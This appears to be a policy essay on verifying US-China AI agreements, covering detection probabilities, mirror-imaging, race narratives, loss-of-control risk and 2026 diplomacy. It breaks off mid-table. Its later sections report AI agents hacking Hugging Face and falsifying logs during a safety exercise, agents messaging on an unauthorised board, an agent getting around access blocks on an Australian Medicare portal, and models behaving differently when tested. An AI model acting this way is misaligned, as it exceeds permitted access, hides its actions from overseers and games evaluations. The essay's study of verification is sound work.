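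States could limit only the AI training runs they can monitor from outside and leave smaller ones legal, much as the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left underground nuclear tests legal. The treaty worked because both sides could accept whatever the other learned from underground tests. A similar AI agreement would reassure a state that fears a rival gaining a decisive advantage only while the legal training runs remained too small to provide one.

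## Misjudging what the rival believes

Some Soviet officials kept developing biological weapons, believing that the United States was secretly doing the same. They had a false second-order belief, a belief about what the other side believes. Governments negotiating over AI also need second-order beliefs, because a rival's temptation to cheat depends on what the rival thinks AI is worth.

A government may judge what its rival believes by assuming that the rival sees the situation the same way, which intelligence analysts call mirror-imaging. An American official who expects AI to be decisive may assume that Xi Jinping does too. Davis (1992), in *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, explains that analysts rely on assumptions because they have to estimate when the facts run out, and their estimates depend on their "mind-set", a framework built from everything they have learned about a subject.

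The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) that policymakers tend to see what they expect, especially if the evidence is ambiguous. He cited an experiment in which psychologists showed participants some playing cards with the suits in the wrong colours. Participants found these harder to recognise than normal cards, and some at first mistook them for normal ones.

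Jervis thinks it can be rational to interpret evidence to fit existing beliefs. Nobody can revise a well-supported view every time an awkward fact turns up, and evidence about another state's intentions usually has several explanations. He points out that a nearby golf ball can look exactly like a distant basketball to someone looking with one eye. Winston Churchill was right about Hitler, but Jervis thinks he fitted each Nazi action into his existing views much as Neville Chamberlain did.

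### What a wrong guess costs

Suppose Washington thinks Beijing would gain 100 from cheating, but Beijing itself expects to gain only 5. With a penalty of 10, as before, Washington asks for a detection probability of 0.91 when 0.33 would be enough.

That mistake could prevent an agreement both states want. With the inspection costs used earlier, inspections with a detection probability of 0.91 would cost China 100, while those with a probability of 0.33 would cost it 5. If China valued the agreement at 10, it would accept the looser inspections but refuse the stricter ones.

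The table shows what happens for each combination of what the rival believes and what the other state assumes it believes.

| Rival's actual view of AI | Assumed view | Detection probability requested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An industry (gain of 5) | An industry | 0.33 | Light inspections deter cheating |
| An industry (gain of 5) | Decisive | 0.91 | The rival refuses, and both lose a workable agreement |
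| Decisive (gain of 100) | Decisive | 0.91 | Inspections deter cheating, if the rival admits them |
| Decisive (gain of 100) | An industry | 0.33 | The rival signs and cheats |

The mistake in the last row does by far the most damage. Inspectors would miss two violations in three, so a state that would lose 1,000 from undetected cheating would lose about 667 on average. If it wrongly suspects a harmless rival, it loses only the agreement, which is worth 10. It should therefore accept the light inspections only if it thinks the chance that its rival is racing is below about 1.5 percent. Even an official who thought Beijing was probably interested only in growth could reasonably insist on strict inspections, so demanding them does not prove that the official is mirror-imaging.

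But a state that wrongly suspects its rival can lose more than the agreement if its suspicion helps start a race. If that race left the state worse off by another 100, it could accept the light inspections as long as it put the chance that its rival was racing below about 14 percent.

Learning more about the rival can also substitute for improving inspections. In the earlier example, cutting the estimated chance of cheating from 0.2 to 0.02 lowered the required detection probability from 0.95 to 0.5.

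### Is the race an American invention?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list the belief that a rival is racing, or soon will be, among the four main assumptions behind the case for racing to AGI. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

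Ó hÉigeartaigh calls it plausible that the leader in AI could one day make its lead permanent, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). But he objects to the claim that China is already racing for such a lead. He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued against it in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China in September 2025. They found that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent, and they saw no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-type project. They wrote that the real race was between American companies.

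Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the idea spread. China's 2017 plan alarmed American technology and defence circles. That year, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American innovation would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

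In 2021, a national commission chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. The Biden administration restricted chip exports in October 2022. After ChatGPT came out the following month, Transformer reports, the idea that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance became popular among policymakers.

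Jacob Helberg, a member of the congressional commission that recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for evidence of this in the commission's report. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, he notes that the 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in the sections recommending that the United States race to build it. He compares the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. New intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

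These critics are not all independent, since Transformer's article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. Lovely's search through the commission's report is separate evidence, but it shows only that the commissioners published no proof. He says he is not claiming that China is definitely not racing. He relies partly on the 2017 plan, which reveals little about what Chinese leaders privately thought seven years later. A company's interest in exaggerating a threat also does not show that the threat is false.

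Other writers think both governments are afraid of losing. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reports that AGI's possible military uses are causing "fear and awe" in Beijing as well as Washington. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that both governments know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first. Mirror-imaging would lead writers to describe the two sides as this similar, but they could still be right.

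Mirror-imaging can also lead an official to underestimate a rival. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. David Sacks, when he was Trump's AI czar, said that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology. Officials with such views who assumed that Beijing shared them could miss a Chinese push for AGI, which is the situation in the last row of the table.

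### What Beijing thinks Washington wants

Beijing might similarly mistake a sincere fear of advanced AI in Washington for an excuse to contain China, as the *Global Times* may have done with Amodei's call for a slowdown. Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, just as the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan. The plan opens by saying that the United States is racing for "global dominance" in AI, and a Chinese participant at the meeting said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

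Chinese officials have other reasons for suspicion. The Wire China notes that the international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions and that Washington put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. Bessent wrote in 2026 that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Chinese officials probably heard more than concern for safety in that statement. Jervis made a similar point about Americans who distrusted anything the Soviets praised, arguing that their distrust was logical if they believed the Soviet Union was aggressive.

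Beijing is at least partly right to see the chip controls as containment, since they were meant to slow China down. But according to Transformer, the Biden administration imposed them partly because it feared what would happen if China reached AGI first. Beijing would therefore be wrong to conclude from the containment that the fear was fake.

Misjudging a rival's beliefs would affect negotiations over inspections. Suppose Washington really expects a loss of 1,000 from undetected cheating and asks for a 0.95 probability of detecting it, but Beijing thinks the true loss is 20 and that the Americans mainly want to spy on Chinese data centres. Beijing would refuse and wait for a lower demand. Washington might then take the refusal as a sign that China had something to hide and become even less willing to compromise.

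A rival could also suspect the verification equipment itself. UTS (2025), an analysis from the University of Technology Sydney, reports that the Chinese government summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over a capability it suspected in the company's chips, and that Nvidia denied the chips had it. China would probably raise similar questions about a monitoring device that Americans had attached to Chinese chips.

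### The German bomb

American fear of a German atomic bomb shows how a reasonable guess about a rival can be wrong. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Refugee physicists in Britain and the United States knew how capable their former colleagues were and expected them to see the same possibilities.

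By 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb was unlikely to arrive in time to affect the war, and German nuclear research remained small. The Allies learned this only later, mainly in November 1944, when the American intelligence mission Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to building a bomb.

The Americans understandably assumed the worst until then. They had no inspectors in Germany, and a German bomb could have lost them the war, so even a small chance of one justified a large effort.

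The Manhattan Project continued after the United States learned that Germany had given up on a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left when he found out, but almost everyone else stayed, and the United States tested its first bomb in July 1945. In a reply to Lovely that Obsolete reprints, the essayist Gwern writes that the original reason for building the bomb had become irrelevant by then. The American bomb ensured that other countries, above all the Soviet Union, would want one.

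An American AI programme might be just as hard to stop, since companies would keep building better models for profit even if somebody proved that China was not racing. Gwern asks what the United States would do after winning a race that China had never joined. It might have AGI for a year or two before China caught up, and he doubts that supporters of racing have a plan for what comes next.

### How a false belief comes true

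German leaders knew little about the American atomic bomb project, so American fear of a German bomb did not push Germany to build one. But Chinese leaders can read American strategy documents and see American data centres being built.

Suppose Washington wrongly decides that China is racing, and responds by spending more, restricting chips and calling AI decisive. Chinese leaders who thought of AI as an industry now have to explain this behavior. They may suspect that the Americans know something China does not. Even if the Americans are mistaken, a country that thinks it is about to gain a decisive advantage could be dangerous. Both possibilities give China more reason to want the best models itself. If China then gathers its chips into larger clusters and tells its laboratories to keep their work secret, Washington will take this as proof that it was right.

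Inspections could stop deterring Beijing even if it adopted only part of the American view of AI's stakes. If inspectors catch half of all violations and the penalty is 10, they deter any rival that expects to gain less than 10 from cheating. A rival whose expected gain rose from 5 to 11 would start to cheat.

*An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that race rhetoric could increase the risk of conflict, and others have since repeated the warning. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel forced to race if the race narrative takes hold. The research firm Rhodium Group says that American technology controls and Chinese retaliation are already producing a "snowball effect", and that a cornered China might look for leverage in the Taiwan Strait.

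So far, though, the prophecy has been slow to fulfil itself. Altman was reportedly warning of a Chinese Manhattan Project in 2017, but nine years later Rendall and colleagues still find that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. China's confidence in catching up may help explain this. According to Gwern's summary, the physicist Steve Hsu met investors, officials and researchers there in 2024 and found a "quiet confidence" that China could follow a few years behind and still win commercially. This evidence is second-hand and two years old, but a government that expects to catch up cheaply has less reason to panic about falling behind.

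Reassurance is not always the right remedy either. Jervis describes a Cold War dispute between theorists who thought American threats were frightening a defensive Soviet Union and those who thought only firm deterrence would restrain an aggressive one. He argued that they disagreed about what the Soviet Union wanted rather than about general theory. Similarly, American restraint would calm a China interested mainly in growth but would help one that was secretly racing.

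### Signs of a race

A state racing to AGI would probably concentrate its chips in large clusters, which are harder to hide than a change of policy. Transformer calls this concentration a necessary condition for any serious state effort and finds that Beijing has made no concerted move towards it. But this does not prove that Beijing isn't racing, because the shortage of chips could delay a government that wanted to concentrate them, and a secret project might borrow a company's data centre. Greater concentration would not prove that the state was racing either, because American companies build huge clusters for commercial reasons.

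**Secrecy.** In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals. He wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb, and he was right. Rendall and colleagues see nothing like that level of secrecy in AI yet. If Chinese laboratories that now publish their methods and models all stopped at once, it would be a similar warning. Smaller steps are harder to interpret. Amadori and colleagues cite travel warnings to Chinese AI leaders, for example, but a government might issue those only to protect trade secrets.

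Analysts can also look at how closely a government directs its AI companies. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, describes Chinese laboratories as fierce competitors and says neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. But he accepts that the Chinese state can direct companies when it thinks important interests are at stake. It has pushed some leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release, and companies need its approval to buy Nvidia's H200. A government trying to reach AGI as soon as possible would be unlikely to make it harder for its laboratories to get better chips, but one preparing for a longer race might accept the delay to stop depending on American suppliers.

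Chinese developers have much less money than American ones. Transformer reports that Zhipu (now Z.ai) raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. But a follower can match a leader's model for much less money, and a government can hide some of its spending. Amadori and colleagues point to Bank of China funding as a possible sign of racing, though a bank might equally lend to AI companies as part of ordinary industrial policy.

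These signs would have to be quite informative to change what inspectors need to achieve. To lower its estimate of the chance of cheating from 20 percent to 2 percent, Washington would need evidence about 12 times as likely to come from a state that would comply as from one that would cheat. If each sign were three times as likely to come from a complying state, two independent signs would fall slightly short and three would be more than enough. But these signs are not independent, because a chip shortage alone could explain both the dispersed computing and the low spending. Together they are reassuring, but probably not enough for a state that expects a loss of 1,000.

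A Chinese analyst could apply the same tests to the United States. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and keep their best models closed, and the government says in its plan that the country is in a race. The analyst might well conclude that Washington is directing a race to AGI, even though the companies would do much of this for profit anyway.

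## Shared fear of losing control of AI as a separate reason to verify

In the examples so far, a state that cheats without getting caught always gains from it. A state that secretly trained a very capable AI model might not, because it could lose control of the model. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. A state might want to guard against this even if it did not care who led in AI, since an accident in a rival's data centre could harm it too.

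### How the danger changes the temptation to cheat

In the earlier example, a rival that stood to gain 100 from undetected cheating and faced a penalty of 10 complied only if inspectors had at least a 0.91 chance of catching it. Suppose now that its hidden project has a chance s of ending in a disaster that costs the rival itself D. If inspectors miss the project, the rival's average gain falls from G to

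(1 − s)G − sD.

In the table, this figure replaces G in the deterrence formula, and a disaster means a loss of 1,000. The calculation assumes that inspectors who find the project stop it before anything goes wrong.

| Chance of disaster (s) | Average gain if undetected | Detection probability that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 89 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 45 | 0.82 |
| 0.08 | 12 | 0.55 |
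| 0.1 | −10 | none |

The temptation disappears once the rival puts the chance of disaster above about 9 percent. The required probability falls mostly near that point, so a government slightly worried about losing control needs almost as much inspection as one that is not worried at all.

A rival that saw AI as an industry and expected to gain only 5 would no longer be tempted once the chance of disaster reached about 0.5 percent. But a government that thinks of AI as something like electricity may also think a disaster on this scale is impossible.

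### What an accident would cost everyone else

The same fear makes the other state more demanding, because an AI system that escaped its operators would probably not stay in one country. Suppose the disaster would cost that state 1,000 as well. An undetected violation then costs it the usual loss, L, if the rival keeps control and 1,000 if the rival does not, which averages (1 − s)L + 1,000s. If the agreement is worth 10 and the chance of cheating is 0.2, as before, the state needs these detection probabilities:

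| Loss if the rival keeps control (L) | No risk of disaster | 5 percent risk | 10 percent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | none | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The state with a loss of 20 did not need inspectors before, but now it does. The state with a loss of 1,000 demands no more than before, because it already thought its rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Fear of losing control therefore brings the two states' standards closer by making the less worried state stricter.

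A rival that fears for its own safety is also less likely to cheat. If that fear cut the chance of cheating from 0.2 to 0.02, the states with losses of 20 and 100 would need no inspectors even at a 10 percent risk. But this effect depends on the rival's own estimate of the danger. If the verifying state puts the risk at 10 percent and its rival puts it at 1 percent, the rival is almost as tempted to cheat as it would be without the fear, and the verifying state has more to lose if it does.

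The fear could help an agreement most by making it more valuable. Suppose an open race would also risk a disaster, and the agreement cut that risk by 5 percentage points. The agreement would then be worth 60 to each state instead of 10. The state with a loss of 1,000 would need a detection probability of at least 0.70, and with the inspection costs used earlier, the inspected state could accept up to 0.86. When the agreement was worth 10, the first state needed at least 0.95 and the inspected state could accept no more than 0.5, so no standard suited both.

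### Racing and cutting corners

Rendall and colleagues cite *Racing to the precipice* (2016), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of care, from 0 (certain disaster) to 1 (perfect safety). Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins, and the winner's level of care is the chance of avoiding disaster. Teams also have a level of "enmity", which ranges from 0, where a team does not mind if another team succeeds, to 1, where it thinks another team's success would be as bad as a disaster.

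If every team knows the others' skill, the most care the leader can take without being overtaken equals its lead divided by the enmity. If it took more, the second team would do better to reduce its own care and overtake it. A leader ahead by 0.2 therefore has a 20 percent chance of avoiding disaster if enmity is 1, but an 80 percent chance if enmity is 0.25. A state that expects AI to be decisive is in effect a team with high enmity, so its beliefs would make the race more dangerous even if its engineers were no less competent.

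The model also implies that the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, which is awkward for supporters of verification. Inspectors who only reported how close the rival was could encourage both sides to take more risks. However, the teams in the model have no agreement to limit themselves, so this is mainly a warning against transparency without such an agreement.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. In one, AGI with the wrong goals seizes power. In another, each AI system does what its users intend, but competition pushes people to hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer take them back. Inspectors would find this gradual loss of control much harder to detect than a seizure of power, because there might never be an incident to report.

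Rendall and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that no state wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence, so each has reason to share any method it finds for preventing that. They compare this to the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The Soviets had their own reasons for wanting such devices, so the United States could benefit from sharing the idea without sending inspectors to check whether they used it.

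### How worried each side is

Scientists from both countries have described the danger in similar terms. Researchers including China's Andrew Yao and Canada's Yoshua Bengio have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that began in Britain in 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In Venice that September, the group called for research that would let states check safety claims made by developers, and possibly by other states.

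AI researchers in general are divided. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also quote a review from the same year by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems posed a large threat to human existence or that they posed none.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, warned that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to take control from people. Xi raised the subject with Trump at the White House on 24 September 2026, saying the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

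Americans had a more concrete reason to worry. In July 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. VOA, relaying a Reuters report, adds that the agents were taking part in a safety exercise at the time. METR, which investigated the attack, thought they were mainly trying to find out how the exercise would be scored. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal.

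The Hugging Face breach was not a full loss of control, because OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it knew about them. But the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Even an honest government that had promised to warn its rival about such an incident could not have done so for a week.

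In September OpenAI called on governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing information about threats. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify "recklessness". Analysts who spoke to ABC News agreed that runaway AI was in theory a threat to both countries but disagreed about how likely it was. Sarah Kreps told the network that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but they value AI so much for global competition that it is very difficult to "take aggressive action together".

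### From Washington to Shenzhen

The 2026 talks between the two governments grew out of trade negotiations. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead those negotiations, set up an AI dialogue during consultations from 20 to 23 September and held a first session, according to China's Commerce Ministry (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). Xi was in Washington that week on a state visit, and afterwards each government published a short text on what they had agreed.

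*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost identical. The two countries would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November and create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither passage defines "incident", and Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what kinds of notification each side would give the other.

The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text uses the term "AI". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The dispute over the name is trivial, but it is a reason for caution about later American accounts of what Xi agreed to.

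Officials then described a wider agenda than the one in the September texts. Bessent said future talks could cover responding to autonomous agents that nobody can control and keeping cyber and biological weapons capabilities away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A Chinese spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance, Yeni Şafak reports. In his 10 November speech promising an exchange of testing methods, Bessent said the two sides would also discuss "keeping human judgment firmly in command" of the technology, The Straits Times reports.

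Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account relayed by Global Times (2026), Xi called for better communication to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. No new agreement on AI appears in the account.

The next day in Washington, Trump said of AI, "Problem is, it may be too super," and announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China, but found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. At the same press conference, Trump also repeated his line about winning.

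Bessent also announced a more specific promise that day, on military AI. He said the two presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. This would extend a narrower understanding from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons under human control. But the evidence for the new promise is Bessent's own account. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems. It also asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike.

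TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very hard, because a satellite can show that an army has fired a missile but not whether an officer thought about the machine's advice before approving it. An officer who approves every recommendation within a second would satisfy the words of the promise. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations, and that China's armed forces want AI partly so that they can decide faster than their enemies.

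By early December, neither government seemed to have published joint rules, a monitoring scheme or an account of a November session. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to The Standard's *Pyongyang’s Beijing pivot* (2026). The main American step that month was domestic. On 3 December, the companies that had signed a White House accord on AI agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor their models' safety. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they will also announce controls to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", a phrase that also fits the Hugging Face breach.

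These auditors will work for American companies and have no obligations to Beijing. They could still make a later agreement easier, because inspectors can check existing records with less effort than it would take to create them.

### Checking safety instead of size

Safety rules are in one respect easier to verify than a cap on computing power, because a government that fears losing control of AI would want to follow many of them anyway.

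Safety rules also avoid one objection to a cap on training. Although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, they set out an argument that researchers may be able to learn how to control powerful AI only by studying it, and may need its help. If that is right, a cap would also slow safety research, whereas a rule about testing or containment would let it continue.

Governments can exchange methods for testing AI models before release without showing each other any models. Checking that a developer ran the tests and acted on the results requires much more access. Inspectors would need to see the scores or repeat the tests, and the results of a hacking test reveal how good the model is at hacking, which is among the facts about AI most likely to be a military secret. Passing a test may also mean less than it seems to, because, as Rendall and colleagues note, the most advanced systems can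 often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result.

Inspectors would also have to examine where tests take place, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. To verify containment, inspectors could check whether a test network is connected to the internet and measure its traffic. They would learn less about the model this way than by testing it, but they would still have to enter the building.

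Incident reports need the least access, but they depend on domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold for sharing those reports. The United States has no such federal law. Triolo thinks an agent that gained unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger for a report. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that shuts down a hospital.

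A state can partly check its rival's reports against what it learns from victims, journalists and its own intelligence agencies. If a government concealed ten serious incidents and its rival had an independent 30 percent chance of learning about each, the chance that all ten stayed secret would be less than 3 percent. Incidents that harm people abroad would be the hardest to hide. An agent that misbehaved inside a closed military laboratory might leave no trace outside it, and a government would most want to hide incidents of this kind.

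The receiving state would also have to decide whether to believe an explanation. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government could report a deliberate attack as an accident, and other states might not believe a government that had suffered a real one. Records of what the agent did would help settle the question, but they could also expose how a company trains its models. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect such sensitive information.

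None of these methods would find a hidden cluster. A state could test its declared models carefully, report every incident and still run a secret project, which would probably be less safe than its public ones because the staff could not ask outsiders to check their work. Safety verification would reassure a state that mainly fears accidents, but it would do much less for one that expects AI to give one side a decisive advantage, because that state most fears a rival's model that does exactly what the rival wants.

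### Each side may trust its own engineers

A government could believe that AI is dangerous in general and still think its own project was safe, since every government has reasons to think well of its own engineers. ABC News reports that one of Anthropic's leading safety researchers warned in September of a 10 percent chance that AI could "kill all humans" in the next decade. That is just above the 9 percent at which the temptation disappeared in the example. But the estimate covers everyone's AI over ten years. The leader of one secret project could accept it and still put the danger from that project at 1 percent.

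If several states judge the danger differently, the least worried one is the most likely to go ahead. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse". Inspectors would then mostly have to deal with the governments least deterred by fear of disaster.

Aschenbrenner used the danger of losing control of AI as an argument for racing. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that a healthy American lead would leave room to slow down at the critical moment and "get safety right". They object that he assumed China would not start a war to prevent such a lead, and that Washington would use it for safety. According to the calculations in *Racing to the precipice*, a larger lead allows more care, but only if the leader chooses to take it and the second team does not respond by taking more risks.

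Fear of disaster also fails to restrain a state that is more afraid of losing. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind. Suppose a state is sure that its rival is already cheating and that it will lose 1,000 if it holds back, at least as much as it would lose in a disaster. If racing would prevent that loss, the state does better to race at any risk of disaster short of certainty. Inspectors who could show that the rival was complying would remove that reason to race. Even a state that was terrified of losing control might therefore need verification before it would hold back.

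Safety research can also weaken the deterrent. If the two countries shared a method that cut the chance of disaster from 10 percent to 1 percent, deterring a rival that had not been tempted to cheat before would again require a 90 percent chance of detection. The method would still be worth sharing if both sides were likely to race anyway, because it would make the race less deadly. But a government that expected AI to be decisive might hesitate to help its rival build a more obedient model.

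### Talks as a way to buy time

Either government could use the talks to calm its critics while trying to get further ahead or catch up. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said that the United States leads but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship would allow, VOA reports. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

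American supporters of a slowdown often say that it should wait until the United States has a bigger lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. None had a clear answer, and she infers from American policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". She thinks the obstacle is mostly anxiety about China, which better benchmark scores would not relieve. If she is right, the United States may never keep a promise to accept limits later, from a position of strength.

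So far, the talks have required very little of either side. An incident channel does not stop anyone from training a model, so even a state racing at full speed would lose nothing by agreeing to one. The channel could still prevent a war if an escaped agent attacked a power grid and the victim mistook the attack for a deliberate one. But agreeing to it is weak evidence that either government fears losing control enough to hold back. A government would give up part of its lead if it delayed its own model because the other side had reported a dangerous fault in a similar one, and neither has yet said it would accept such a delay.

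## What middle powers believe and why they might want verification

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 would connect only those two governments. In the same week, Australia announced that an AI agent from OpenAI had broken into one of its government websites. The break-in happened in June, and Australia learned of it from OpenAI 12 weeks later.

Australia is a middle power, a state with economic or diplomatic weight but no AI programme to match America's or China's. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines the term more narrowly, as a place that hosts no developer of the most capable models. The government of such a place cannot regulate a model where a company builds it, but can influence how the company deploys it, for example when the company wants to sell there.

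### An agent in the Medicare portal

On 18 June, during an internal OpenAI test, an agent was looking for figures on public spending on medicines. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent began with ordinary requests to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When some information was blocked, the agent found a way around the restriction. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

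Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was angrier about the delay. OpenAI said it had spotted the activity in August and then needed time to establish the facts. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company told the government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox for disclosures. Australia's systems had missed the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators will ask why.

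A rule requiring OpenAI to report incidents as soon as it found them would have removed only part of the delay, because at least 44 of the 84 days between the breach and the email passed before OpenAI noticed anything. To learn of such an incident sooner, a third country would need someone to watch the tests, which take place in data centres it has no right to enter.

### Growth, dependence and danger

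Middle-power governments describe AI in at least three ways, and many of them use all three.

Middle powers often describe AI as a source of growth. Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 was mostly about data centres, skills and adoption. The following month, President Emmanuel Macron announced about €109 billion of mostly private AI investment in France. South Korea's government wants the country to rank among the world's top three in AI. Leaders of the G20 group of large economies called for AI to be "development-oriented" in their Johannesburg declaration of November 2025, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. This is close to the Chinese government's official wording.

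Other statements treat AI as a source of dependence on foreign suppliers. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to cooperate against coercion by the great powers. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* applies this argument to AI. It says that the United States and China host about 90 percent of the world's supercomputing capacity, and that Washington has already used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain. A government worried about dependence may fear losing access to American models more than it fears a hidden Chinese computing cluster.

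The third view, that AI is a danger produced by others, became much more prominent in September 2026. On 21 September, the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), organised by Norway and Finland. They asked for mandatory testing before deployment and shared reporting of serious incidents, and urged UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and "enable verification". According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave both growth and danger as reasons for joining, saying he wanted his country to benefit from AI but that the risks cross borders.

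In November, nine countries joined the United States in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that they promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. The table shows which of ten middle powers signed each text when it was published.

| State | Call for control (September) | US-led supply-chain declaration (November) |
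|---|---|---|
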